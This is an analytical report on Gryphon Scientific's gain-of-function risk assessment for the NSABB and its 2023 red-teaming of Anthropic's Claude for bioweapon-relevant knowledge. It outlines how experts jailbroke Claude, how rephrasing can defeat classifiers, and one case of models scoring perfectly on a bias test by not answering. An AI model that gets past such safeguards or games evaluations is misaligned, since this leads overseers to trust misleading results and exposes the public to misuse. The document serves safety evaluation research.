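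The larger difficulty was that Gryphon expressed the risks as ratios and the benefits as descriptions, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The ratios could show that a modified virus needed better safety measures than its natural relative, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. An experiment that makes a nearly harmless virus a hundred times riskier may still be safer than routine work on some natural viruses, and Casagrande asked whether it made sense to stop funding such experiments while continuing to pay for the routine work. He proposed that the government set a maximum tolerable risk for each level of laboratory containment and apply it to natural and modified viruses alike.

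## How was the gain-of-function assessment received, and what did it change?

The NSABB used Gryphon's study mainly to identify a small group of experiments that deserved extra review, and that review became federal policy in 2017. The board did not set the risk limits that Casagrande proposed. Scientists on both sides of the debate criticised the study. Opponents of the research thought Gryphon had understated the risks and overstated the benefits, while some who did or relied on the research thought nearly the reverse. Both sides objected to using the 1918 influenza virus as a benchmark.

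### What the board took from the study

The board discussed Gryphon's draft on 7 and 8 January 2016, and outside critics had little time to prepare. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained of having less than a month to review about a thousand pages and addressed only the chapter on laboratory accidents. Some speakers may have relied on the executive summary. Gryphon's Corey Meyer told the meeting that the full report better explained the methods' strengths and limits.

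A working group of NSABB members was more favourable. Its draft recommendations of 6 May called the study "comprehensive, objective, reasonable", though they also listed several weaknesses. The full board met on 24 May to finalise the recommendations, and NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) lists the same seven findings as the draft. Only one of the findings cites Gryphon's results directly.

| Finding | Main grounds |
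|---|---|
| Only a small subset of gain-of-function research needs more oversight | Gryphon's accident assessment, which identified the riskiest changes |
| The government already has several policies for managing the risks | Review of existing policies |
| Those policies do not cover all the worrying research | Review of existing policies |
| Policy should adapt as knowledge improves | Uncertainty in the risk-benefit assessment, and the policy review |
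| Some studies should not go ahead | Ethics, and the need to judge each experiment separately |
| Safety needs both federal and institutional oversight | General principles of laboratory safety |
| The issues are international | Talks with foreign governments and scientific bodies |

The working group treated a risk five to ten times that of the starting strain as a substantial increase, but thought that a doubling probably fell within the uncertainty of the data.

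Critics had more influence than Gryphon on the definition of the risky subset, which the board called "research of concern". In January the working group had proposed that research would qualify if the resulting pathogen would spread easily, cause severe disease and probably resist control measures. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, wanted to drop the condition about resistance. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued that drugs and vaccines were too scarce in much of the world to limit a pandemic. In a letter printed in NSABB's *Written Public Comments* (2016), the physician David Fedson had similarly said that current countermeasures would fail to reach more than 90 percent of the world's people. The May draft kept two conditions, severe disease and wide, uncontrollable spread, and a global shortage of treatments could count toward the second.

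The board's definition depends on how dangerous the resulting virus would be, while Gryphon had measured how much more dangerous it would be than its parent. The board's definition could therefore trigger a review of some harmless experiments. At the May meeting, Meyer asked the board to consider exempting slight changes to viruses that were already dangerous, such as adding a gene that makes the virus glow, which adds no risk by Gryphon's measure.

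Casagrande told the same meeting that the draft did not fit well with Gryphon's findings on viruses that evade immunity. He was probably right. Gryphon had found that immune evasion could considerably raise the risk from seasonal influenza. The working group accepted this in general, but it classed the immune-evasion studies that scientists commonly use to choose vaccine strains as having no significant risk.

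### Ratios without a baseline

The working group's main complaint about the accident assessment, which Casagrande shared, was that a ratio means little without the risk it multiplies. In an invented example, work on one natural virus has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting a pandemic, so a modification that makes it ten times riskier adds nine chances in a billion. Work on another virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, so a modification that doubles the risk adds another 1 in 10,000, which is about 11,000 times as much added risk. Gryphon's ratios would make the first modification look worse.

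Stephen Eubank, who studies epidemics at Virginia Tech, questioned Gryphon's baseline. According to NSABB's minutes of the January meeting, he pointed out that a laboratory working with a highly dangerous virus has an infinitely higher chance of an accident involving it than one that doesn't. Gryphon's baseline makes sense if scientists would otherwise study the unmodified virus, but if they would otherwise do something unrelated, the right baseline is zero and no ratio can be calculated.

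Eubank also warned that the models might miscalculate the size of an event by treating related events as independent. The National Research Council had raised the same objection to the Kansas laboratory assessment four years earlier. Casagrande defended his methods in general terms and acknowledged many limitations, but the minutes record no specific answer on this point.

Ron Fouchier, whose Dutch laboratory had produced one of the disputed H5N1 viruses, thought the study overstated the danger of the work. He said that any absolute estimate was hypothetical because nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant pathogens, and that Gryphon had ignored the extra protections in laboratories like his. Lipsitch thought the estimated chances of infection and escape were "inexplicably low", in the words of the minutes, but still high enough to rule out the most worrying experiments.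 He also thought it unreasonable to judge the field by its best laboratories, since pathogens had reached other settings through mistakes.

Casagrande replied that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the study and that nobody should base policy on them. He wanted the people affected to decide what level of risk was acceptable. He also said he had expected the analysis to support Lipsitch's view that most of the risk came from events outside containment. Instead, Gryphon found that reports often confused incidents with infections and many of the incidents had damaged public trust without making anyone ill.

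Both replies are reasonable but incomplete. A government that followed the advice not to rely on absolute estimates would lack the figures it needs to apply a maximum tolerable risk. Although spills are not infections, the United States had no complete system for recording either, so a short list of known infections is weak evidence that few occurred.

### The 1918 comparison

Gryphon found in its draft that no modification to pandemic influenza greatly raised the risk. The finding depended on comparing modified viruses with the 1918 strain, which was already so dangerous that modifications could add little risk.

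Tom Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, rejected the 1918 virus as a threshold of acceptable risk. He thought that experiments that could start a deadly pandemic needed an extraordinary and unique benefit to justify them. Lipsitch said Gryphon had never justified treating work on the 1918 virus as acceptable. Dan Jernigan of the CDC, who spoke about the research's value for public health, also questioned the choice of threshold and said the study neglected immunity in the population. Kanta Subbarao, an influenza researcher at NIH, thought the study exaggerated how susceptible people now were to the 1918 virus.

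Casagrande replied that the full report let readers use any strain as the comparator. Board members still asked for other comparators in the summary, and Gryphon agreed to add them. In his next presentation, Casagrande named the 1957 pandemic virus as the new riskiest natural strain, and this change of comparator overturned the draft's reassuring result for pandemic influenza. Compared with that virus, making a strain more contagious added little risk, but making it deadlier could raise the risk tenfold or more.

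The correction had a limited effect on the board's work. The May draft explained the problem with the 1918 comparison, but it still reported the old result for pandemic influenza and cited the December 2015 version of the study.

Casagrande conceded the technical criticism but thought that any other natural strain would be just as arbitrary. He attributed much of the disagreement to different opinions about the acceptable baseline. That seems right about Inglesby, who objected to accepting such a risk at all. It does not fully answer Jernigan and Subbarao, who had identified an error about immunity, which Gryphon corrected.

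### Interviews and the value of the research

Inglesby said the benefits assessment mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. He wanted a public forum that included vaccine manufacturers and disease-surveillance experts. Lipsitch said the assessment revealed major conflicts of interest, because the claims of unique benefits came from scientists already doing the work. He also said rich countries would receive most of the benefits while everyone bore the risk. Relman also thought Gryphon had exaggerated how unique the benefits were.

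Casagrande replied that Gryphon had tried to interview both sides, and Meyer said that the researchers it reached saw a strong need for funding to test whether the alternatives worked. The interviews were still unbalanced, because few scientists who used only alternatives responded. The working group also complained that Gryphon had gathered much critical information from interviews but had not always documented it well enough for readers to judge its reliability.

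The bias probably matters least for vaccine production. The working group saw the clearest unique benefit in experiments that help seasonal vaccine strains grow, and it expected such work to fall outside the extra review. It found few unique benefits from gain-of-function research on pandemic influenza. There was still dispute over whether experiments on bird influenza help governments spot dangerous strains. Meyer defended these experiments by pointing out that the CDC combined their findings with other data when it assessed new viruses.

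Fedson's letter shows how an alternative to gain-of-function research could be overlooked. He wanted research into cheap generic drugs that treat the body's response to an infection, an approach that researchers who modify viruses would be unlikely to suggest in an interview. He reported that the first 486 pages of Gryphon's study did not cite his paper on the idea, though he had not read the whole study. His main clinical example was the treatment of about 100 Ebola patients without a proper trial, which is too little evidence to show that the drugs could replace any gain-of-function research.

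Subbarao and John Steel of Emory University made the opposite criticism, that Gryphon had neglected the harm of not doing the research. Gryphon had compared gain-of-function work with alternatives, which accounts for part of that harm, but it never estimated how many people might fall ill because a vaccine arrived late. The working group also wanted such estimates of likelihood and impact, but it accepted that the assessment might be the best anyone could do with the available information.

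### The dispute over published methods

Relman challenged Gryphon's conclusion that, because the methods were already public, little information risk remained for influenza. He argued that new information, or new combinations of old information, could still help someone cause harm, and that nobody could know the motives of everyone who might use it. He added that published work could lead laboratories with weaker safety standards to repeat the experiments. Casagrande agreed that many of Relman's scenarios were possible, but thought someone seeking to cause harm would gain little from making an already contagious virus more contagious.

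His reply addresses the value of one kind of result. It does not deal with Relman's harder point about combining information.

The working group seems to have presented Gryphon's conclusion as more reassuring than it was. Its May draft says Gryphon judged the information risk from future studies to be small for influenza, SARS and MERS, but Gryphon had made an exception for coronaviruses, the family that includes SARS and MERS.

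### The missing accident data

Gryphon's Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) returned to the assessment's lack of an absolute risk estimate in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*. They wrote that without one, the acceptable level of risk had remained unresolved, which distracted people from the policy questions. They attributed the missing estimate to the shortage of measured error rates and the absence of a national system for collecting reports of accidents and near misses.

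Ritterson and Casagrande used aviation as their model. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The government then created a reporting system that let crews admit mistakes without blame. Accident rates later fell to about a third of their early-1970s level, but Ritterson and Casagrande claimed only a correlation, because many other things about flying also improved.

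Some laboratories feared how outsiders would use their reports, especially after a newspaper investigated accidents, and some worried that careful reporting would make them look less safe than other laboratories. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed that the biosafety and research communities first agree on what counts as reportable and find ways to remove these disincentives to reporting.

They asked for $5 million a year for tracking and research, about 0.1% of NIAID's budget. They compared this with the nearly $1 billion a year the government spent through transport safety agencies and the more than $1 billion it spent through agencies overseeing nuclear and chemical safety. Casagrande's 2019 proposal doubled the request to about $10 million.

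Better accident records would help replace Gryphon's borrowed error rates, but calculating new rates would also require knowing how much work the laboratories do. Accident reports also wouldn't show how a new virus spreads in a city, so an absolute estimate of pandemic risk would still depend heavily on models.

The board recommended that the government consider collecting and analysing data on laboratory incidents. Ritterson and Casagrande said it did so partly at their prompting, which makes this one of the firm's clearest effects on the recommendations. They were disappointed when the White House guidance that followed in January 2017 did not address the lack of incident data.

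### Federal policy after the board's report

That guidance asked federal agencies to review the riskiest proposals before paying for them. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process for its own funding, and NIH lifted the three-year pause. The process used the board's two conditions (severe disease and wide, uncontrollable spread) and exempted surveillance and vaccine development. It did not require reviewers to calculate Gryphon's ratios, and it set no maximum tolerable risk.

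In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement policy was ready, and to end such funding in China, Iran and other countries of concern. It covers infectious agents and toxins in general, whereas the 2014 pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

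The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the replacement, but the office had not produced one when the deadline passed in September 2025. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding. The NSABB had asked the government in 2016 to close this gap in oversight.

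## Did Anthropic or Gryphon propose the testing?

Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair, told a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023 that Anthropic "originally approached us to red-team the models" (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). This is good evidence that Anthropic made the first contact, but it doesn't show who chose biology as the subject, designed the test or suggested the later work, any of which could also count as proposing the testing.

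Who proposed the testing affects how far to trust the findings. Because Anthropic approached Gryphon, Gryphon was not paid to look for a danger it had itself brought to the client's attention. As a firm that sold biosecurity advice, it could still expect more work if it found something alarming. Anthropic also picked its own examiner and had a use for alarming results. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the results when he asked senators to require safety tests for new models.

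### How strong is the evidence?

Casagrande was in a position to know, since he led the firm and was writing about ten months after the work began. He made the claim in a written statement for a senator, and Anthropic, a recent client, could easily have corrected him.

He was also a paid party, and a consultancy looks better if a leading AI company sought it out than if it pursued the work itself. But he mentioned Anthropic's approach to Gryphon in passing, to introduce his account of the method, and nothing else in the statement depends on it. The bigger weakness is that he didn't name anyone at Anthropic or say when or how the company got in touch. If the two sides first met at a conference or through a mutual acquaintance, each might remember the other as having raised the idea.

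Anthropic's statements from July 2023 don't conflict with his. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a study with "world-class biosecurity experts". Anthropic published a blog post on the project, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the day after the testimony. Neither document names a contractor or explains how the collaboration started.

Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported in November that Anthropic had hired Gryphon to spend more than 150 hours red-teaming Claude. Semafor attributed this to the July post, but the post doesn't name Gryphon, so the name must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from Casagrande, whom Semafor interviewed. The post credits the 150 hours to "top biosecurity experts", who may have included people from outside Gryphon. "Hired" also leaves open who proposed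 the testing, because companies sometimes hire consultants who pitch to them.

Two facts make Casagrande's version more likely. He told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science, and someone who expected little of them had less reason to propose testing them. Claude had also not been generally released when the work began, so Gryphon is unlikely to have found a problem by using it and then approached Anthropic. Neither point is decisive. Gryphon could have tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and then offered its services to Anthropic.

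### When did the work start?

The testing probably began in early February 2023. Casagrande wrote that Gryphon had worked with model developers since February. On 26 July, Anthropic wrote that the testing had taken place "over the past six months". Amodei had given the Senate the same figure the day before, in writing and in sworn testimony, which appears in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. Six months before those dates is late January, so the accounts agree if six months is a round number. A start at the end of February fits less well because it leaves only five months.

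Casagrande's date covers Gryphon's work with "leading (and niche)" developers in general. He didn't give a separate date for Anthropic, but his word "originally" suggests that it was the first of them. The two sides had to agree on terms before the work began, so Anthropic must have approached Gryphon earlier, in January 2023 or before.

The date of a White House briefing also fits. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates it to April 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) names Casagrande as the briefer, so he had results from a chatbot to show officials by then.

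### Who chose biology?

Anthropic almost certainly proposed the testing, because it took the job to a firm that specialised in biological risk. Anthropic called biology a "test project" for a method that it wanted to repeat in many other fields, and Amodei named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology as areas where similar misuse might be possible, so the company had several subjects to choose from. Anthropic may have first asked for general advice and Gryphon may have steered the conversation, but neither side has described anything like that.

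Amodei gave the fullest early explanation of the choice. He divided the risks of AI into three groups by how soon they might arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Long-term risks, such as losing control of highly autonomous systems, were serious but too abstract for policymakers to tackle directly. He was most concerned about the medium-term risk that, in two to three years, models might become good enough at science to help someone cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology. In his spoken testimony, he said medium-term risks combined "imminence and severity".

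Amodei argued that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people cannot find in textbooks or through a search engine. Few people have that expertise, so few can carry out an attack. He thought a chatbot that supplied it would remove one barrier, even though an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill.

Biology was also useful to Anthropic as practice. Amodei argued that the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with nearer ones first. Anthropic expected its method to help with later problems, such as models that deceive people. It added that people in national security already had expertise that could help developers build tests, and that governments knew the field. Those advantages apply equally to chemical and nuclear weapons, so they don't explain why biology came first.

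All of these reasons date from after the testing, and the results may have influenced them. This problem is worse for Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which appeared more than two years later. It gives two main reasons for concentrating on biology: an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment have made materials less of an obstacle. The point about kits and equipment resembles a trend that Gryphon's analysts measured in 2019, but Anthropic didn't credit them. The severity of an attack was probably a reason from the start, since Amodei had already stressed it in 2023, but there is no comparable sign that falling material costs were.

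Two of the public events that Anthropic cited in July happened too late to have prompted the project. Amodei mentioned that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had raised similar concerns with the Senate on 8 March 2023, but Gryphon had already started work by then. Anthropic and other companies made safety-testing commitments at the White House on 21 July, when the project was nearly over or already finished.

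Anthropic's own plans are a more likely source. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's co-founders, one recalls discussing limits on AI development with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in late 2022. Their idea was a series of thresholds at which a developer would test whether its model had become dangerous and strengthen its protections accordingly. Anthropic later adopted a version of this as its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with that idea would need tests of dangerous abilities and specialists to help write them. The timing fits Anthropic approaching Gryphon a few weeks later, but the co-founder did not mention Gryphon or biology when recalling those discussions, so the connection is a guess.

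### Who designed the test?

Anthropic and Gryphon seem to have designed the testing together, and Gryphon wrote the questions. Casagrande said that after Anthropic approached Gryphon, "we created a rubric", a fixed set of several dozen questions about the stages of developing a weapon. Anthropic said that it and its experts began by defining threat models "together", which meant deciding what information is dangerous, how someone might combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be to matter.

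These accounts are compatible. Anthropic and Gryphon could have agreed on what would count as dangerous, and Gryphon could then have written questions to test for it. Anthropic also controlled the practical conditions, because it provided the model and a secure interface without the monitoring used on its public service.

It is less clear who turned the experts' knowledge into measurements. Anthropic wrote that "we developed quantitative evaluations", where "we" could mean its own staff or the whole team. Casagrande said Gryphon had compared older and newer versions of the models "in collaboration with the developers". Each had some reason to emphasise its own part, since Gryphon was selling its expertise and Anthropic was using the same post to recruit for its new red-teaming team.

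### Who suggested the follow-on work?

Nobody has said publicly, and the clues differ from one project to the next.

Casagrande wrote that Gryphon "worked with Anthropic again" to map ways people might misuse biology other than building a weapon. Anthropic was to use the results in training its models, which suggests that it may have asked for them. But Casagrande's reason for the project was that biology can be misused in far more ways than making weapons, and a biosecurity specialist is more likely than an AI developer to make that point. Either company could have suggested the project.

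There is better evidence that Anthropic wanted a controlled comparison. In its July post, it said a very important next experiment would be to measure how much a model speeds up someone trying to cause harm, compared with a search engine. RAND then ran an experiment of this general kind with Gryphon, comparing teams that had a model with teams that had only the internet. The post doesn't establish that Anthropic proposed or paid for the RAND study, and Casagrande named neither the sponsor nor the model.

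By December Gryphon was also building tests for several developers to use repeatedly. Anthropic had listed automated, repeatable tests among its aims in July, but Casagrande didn't say whether the developers had asked for Gryphon's tests or Gryphon had offered to build them.

He also told the senators that the main shortcoming of the work so far was that nobody had run a large enough experiment. His firm might have won a contract to run one, but his client had reached much the same view months earlier.

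### What is still unknown?

The person at Anthropic who approached Gryphon has not been publicly named, and it is unclear whether anyone introduced the two companies. Neither company has explained why Anthropic chose Gryphon. Anthropic wrote that such work required experts with decades of experience, trusted outside partners and strong information security. Gryphon had the experts and, after years of government contracts, could make a good case that it met the other two requirements. Other contractors and university groups could have made a similar case.

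The terms of the contract are also unknown. The price matters less than whether Gryphon could publish without Anthropic's permission and whether Anthropic could change the findings before anyone else saw them. Casagrande limited his statement to "what can be shared publicly", which could reflect a confidentiality clause, ordinary caution about dangerous information, or both. Federal contract data reveal much about Gryphon's other clients but leave out private customers like Anthropic.

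Emails and meeting notes from before February 2023 would show who wrote first and whether a third party was involved. Early drafts of the contract's statement of work, which sets out what the contractor must do, would show whether biology was already the subject and who proposed the method. The signed contract would settle the questions about payment and publication, and later contracts would help answer those about the follow-on work. Anthropic should have copies of these records, and Gryphon's copies may have gone to Deloitte in the 2024 sale. RAND's project files should show who proposed and paid for its experiment.

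Interviews could fill some of the same gaps. Casagrande could name his first contact, and Anthropic's staff could confirm or dispute his account. Amodei's podcast interview with Patel, which includes about five minutes on bioterrorism, may also give Anthropic's version.

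## What did the 2023 testing of Claude involve, and what did it find?

Biosecurity specialists asked Claude several dozen questions about making a biological weapon, repeated each one at least ten times and judged the answers. Claude made frequent mistakes but sometimes answered like an expert, and versions that stood in for older models did worse. Anthropic thought the danger was probably small in mid-2023 but could become serious within two to three years. These findings are hard to check because neither company published the questions or the scores.

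### How the testing worked

Anthropic and the experts considered more than single answers when they agreed on what would count as dangerous. Anthropic noted that causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming reply was weak evidence of danger. The testers needed to know how often the model was right as well as what it could say.

Gryphon's rubric was a set of questions that ran from choosing a pathogen to carrying out an attack, and concentrated on what Casagrande called "critical knowledge gaps". Covering every stage makes sense because help with most of them may be useless to someone who is stuck on another. Casagrande said his staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity, but he didn't explain how they marked the answers.

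The experts used a secure interface without the public service's monitoring, which might have flagged their questions or blocked their accounts. Their version of Claude probably still had at least some of its safety training, since Anthropic wrote that the experts learned to "jailbreak" it, which means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

Experts spent more than 150 hours on the work, though not all of those hours were necessarily Gryphon's. The text of Anthropic's post doesn't name the firm, but in a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Frontier Threats Assessment (2023)*, the word "experts" links to Gryphon's website, which may be how Semafor made the connection. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a summary of its safety work, says only that the company contracted with "a third party" to test for misuse relevant to national security.

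If the rubric had 40 questions and the testers asked each one ten times, they would have had 400 answers to judge. In 150 hours, they could have spent an average of about 22 minutes on each answer, or less after allowing for the time the experts spent learning how to question the model. That is enough time for a specialist to read an answer properly and look up anything doubtful.

The result also depended on how well the testers questioned the model. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) called red-teaming "more art than science" because nobody had yet standardised it. Red-teaming can miss abilities, because a model may have knowledge that testers fail to draw out. It can also exaggerate what an ordinary user would get, because a virologist knows what to ask, which terms to use and when to press for more detail, and a beginner may not.

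Anthropic tried to reduce the first problem by having its own language model specialists work alongside the biologists. It had learned the value of this from a separate audit by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether models could do things like copy themselves. The auditors did not share the details of their approach, and Anthropic later concluded that with those details it could have helped them find more worrying behaviour. Gryphon's closer collaboration with Anthropic probably revealed more of what Claude could do, but it also meant that Anthropic helped run the tests of its own model.

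### Why ask the same question ten times?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then usually picks at random among the more likely ones. It can therefore give different answers to the same question, so a single try may be misleading. Casagrande gave this as the reason for asking every question at least ten times.

Suppose Claude answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time. A tester who asks once will probably see a wrong answer and conclude that Claude doesn't know. But a user who asks ten times has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer, since the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

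Errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose an attacker needs seven pieces of information and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven right on the first try is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent. A model that looks impressive on single questions would still give the attacker at least one wrong answer about four times out of five.

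The user must also recognise the correct answer. If two of ten answers are right, a beginner who picks one at random is still right only 20 percent of the time. If a user could check each of the seven answers and ask again once when one was wrong, the chance of getting each piece would rise from 80 to 96 percent, and the chance of getting all seven from 21 to 75 percent. The same model would then be far more useful to a trained scientist than to a beginner.

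These figures only illustrate the reasoning, because real errors are not independent. A model may give the same wrong answer every time because it learned a common misconception. It may also get several related steps all right or all wrong. A beginner can sometimes identify the right answer by looking for the one that recurs, but this fails when the recurring answer is the misconception.

Ten tries are enough to separate questions that a model nearly always gets right from those it almost never does, but too few to measure a success rate closely. If Claude answered correctly five times out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. Gryphon needed many more tries to find out whether newer models were better than older ones.

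### The comparison with earlier models

Gryphon and the developers tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year before the study. The test used more than a dozen questions, which Casagrande said were "asked 10,000 times". This could mean 10,000 times each or 10,000 times in total. The difference matters little for precision, because even 10,000 tries spread evenly over 15 questions would give more than 650 per question, enough to measure the success rate on each to within about four percentage points.

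A computer probably marked most of this test. Experts reading 10,000 answers in 150 hours would have had less than a minute for each, even if they did nothing else, and only about four seconds if every question had 10,000 answers. Automatic marking would also fit Anthropic's aim of turning expert knowledge into automated evaluations. It works well when a question has a short, definite answer, but it is less reliable for a page of practical advice that may contain one serious mistake. Neither company has said which kind of question the test used.

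Casagrande reported that the earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer the questions. He inferred that errors and fabrications would be less of a problem in the next generation of models, which he thought could arrive as soon as 2024. He thought the study came at a unique moment. A year earlier, he wrote, Gryphon would probably have concluded that the risk was low because the models did not understand scientific concepts, and a year later models that could "truly aid misuse" might already exist.

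The direction of this trend is believable, since Anthropic also found signs that larger models were more capable and expected that access to tools would make them better still at biology. But the comparison can't support a date as precise as 2024, because Casagrande did not explain how the developers simulated an older model. They might have used smaller models or ones from an earlier stage of training, and either could differ from the models that existed a year before.

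The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the improvement. The test used only some of the rubric's questions, and Casagrande didn't say how Gryphon chose them. If the testers picked questions the current model answered well, earlier versions would tend to look worse, and repeating the test more times would not remove that bias. The questions the current model still got wrong might also be the hardest, in which case later progress could be slower.

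### What the testers found

Anthropic wrote that models could "sometimes produce sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level". They did so often in some of the areas it studied, but not in most. Amodei told the Senate that models could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably", and he described this as showing the first signs of risk.

Casagrande described the results in more worrying terms, writing that models provided useful, accurate and detailed information at every step toward a weapon. They answered almost all the questions correctly at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always, but they also often made mistakes or invented answers.

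The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When the testers ask each question ten or more times, a model that is right only one time in five will usually be right "at least sometimes." Amodei was also describing a harder test, whether models could supply knowledge that people could not find in textbooks or through Google. Casagrande may not have been writing about Claude alone, since he referred to "frontier LLMs" and, according to Rush, Gryphon was working with three leading developers by October 2023.

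The kind of help depended on the user. Casagrande said an experienced scientist could get advice on parts of the process that scientific training doesn't cover. People with less training could get help choosing and obtaining a pathogen, getting around the controls on access to it, and solving laboratory problems.

His most concrete example came from a team member who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory studying a virus capable of causing a pandemic. This person found that models could solve common problems in working with the virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. The team member was very well qualified to judge the answers, but this is one person's opinion about one virus. Manuals and online discussions are also most likely to cover common problems, and the red-teaming did not compare using the model with using only the internet, so it could not show whether the model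 added anything.

The missing baseline also affects Anthropic's main conclusion. The company thought a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with internet access alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". That judgment is reasonable for a model that is sometimes expert and often wrong, but Anthropic had not measured either effect. Casagrande also acknowledged that red-teaming could not show whether the model's knowledge was enough to enable an attack.

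Anthropic warned that the risk could become real in the next two to three years "rather than five or more". Amodei reached the same range by extrapolating from the general pace of AI progress. He told senators that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these figures, as he suggested, gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year.

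Such growth makes better models likely, but it does not show when they will answer a particular set of biology questions reliably, and neither company published a calculation linking growth to that reliability. The forecast is best understood as an informed judgement, and Anthropic's was more cautious than Casagrande's suggestion that dangerous models might arrive within a year. Amodei also expected a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps only if developers failed to put safeguards in place.

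### The safeguards Anthropic tried

Anthropic first changed how it trained Claude. It was already using constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and it now applied this method specifically to biology to make Claude less likely to answer harmful requests. Anthropic reported that straightforward changes like this "meaningfully reduce harmful outputs" by helping the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones.

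It also added classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories such as safe and dangerous and can block the dangerous text. A filter can be useful even if it misses many requests. If an attacker needs seven pieces of information and asks once for each, and the filter stops half of the requests for each piece, the chance that all seven get through is 1 in 128. Anthropic made the same argument without numbers, writing that filters made it harder to obtain the many connected pieces of expert information that an attack requires.

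Anyone who can rephrase a blocked request and try again will succeed much more often than 1 time in 128. Filters therefore work best if the developer also notices repeated attempts. Amodei said Anthropic had built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. By the end of July 2023, the company had applied the training changes and filters to its public model and had listed further measures for every stage of development and release.

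Anthropic published no figures on how well any of this worked. It did not say whether the experts tried to jailbreak the improved model, which would have been the obvious test, or how often that model refused legitimate questions from students, doctors or vaccine researchers. A model can look safe just because it has stopped being useful, as the company knew from experience. Anthropic was pleased when some of its models got a perfect score on an unrelated test for social bias, but after a colleague asked whether they were answering the questions at all, it found that they weren't.

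The safeguards also applied only to models that Anthropic controlled. Amodei warned that someone could steal a model, build one, or adapt one that its developer had released for public download. Anthropic suspected that even a smaller downloadable model, if it was capable enough to begin with, could provide harmful knowledge after extra training on biology.

### The workshops on other kinds of misuse

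For its second project with Anthropic, on misuse other than weapons, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. The experts described scenarios they considered dangerous and the gaps in knowledge that were preventing them. Gryphon then identified the scenarios that developers should give the highest priority.

Casagrande's examples included destroying an ecosystem, worsening the lives of an ethnic minority, crippling industries that depend on biology, and getting into or disrupting laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. Another was using a model to reconstruct information that someone had deliberately removed from a sensitive scientific document. This suggests that filtering out facts about pathogens would not be enough, because each fact might be harmless and the danger would come from the model's ability to work out what was missing.

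In the workshops, experts listed concerns about what a future model might make possible. Casagrande reported no attempt to test whether Claude could already do any of these things. Such a list is still useful to a developer, because it is hard to train a model to refuse a kind of request that nobody has thought of. It can also make a model too cautious, because ecologists and laboratory safety officers ask about some of the same subjects for good reasons.

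By October 2023 Gryphon was also developing sets of questions to measure current models' abilities and predict those of later ones. According to Rush, the questions covered general biology as well as biological warfare. If a model's ability in general biology predicted its ability in the dangerous areas, a developer could learn a good deal from the general questions without handling sensitive material. The firm was also working on "Red Lines", levels of ability at which a model's risks would probably outweigh its benefits.

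### What neither company published

Anthropic and Gryphon described their method in outline but withheld most of what another team would need to check or repeat the work.

| Unpublished | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|
| Questions | Whether they were difficult, and whether correct answers would help an attacker |
| Scores | How often Claude was right, and how far it had improved on earlier versions |
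| Model versions | Which Claude the experts tested, and how close it was to the one the public used |
| Grading rules | Whether an answer with one serious error counted as correct, and whether two experts would have agreed |

The missing version names make the findings hard to interpret. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and Claude 2 in July, while the testing was going on or just after it finished, so the experts may have used several models. Their findings could describe the best of these, the last one, or some mixture.

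The grading rules matter because both companies reported their results in words like "accurate" and "useful". A strict grader might fail a long answer for one wrong quantity, while a lenient one might pass it for getting the general approach right. The same model could therefore be rated "nearly always" right or right only half the time. Casagrande and Anthropic broadly agree on the findings, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they were describing the same work.

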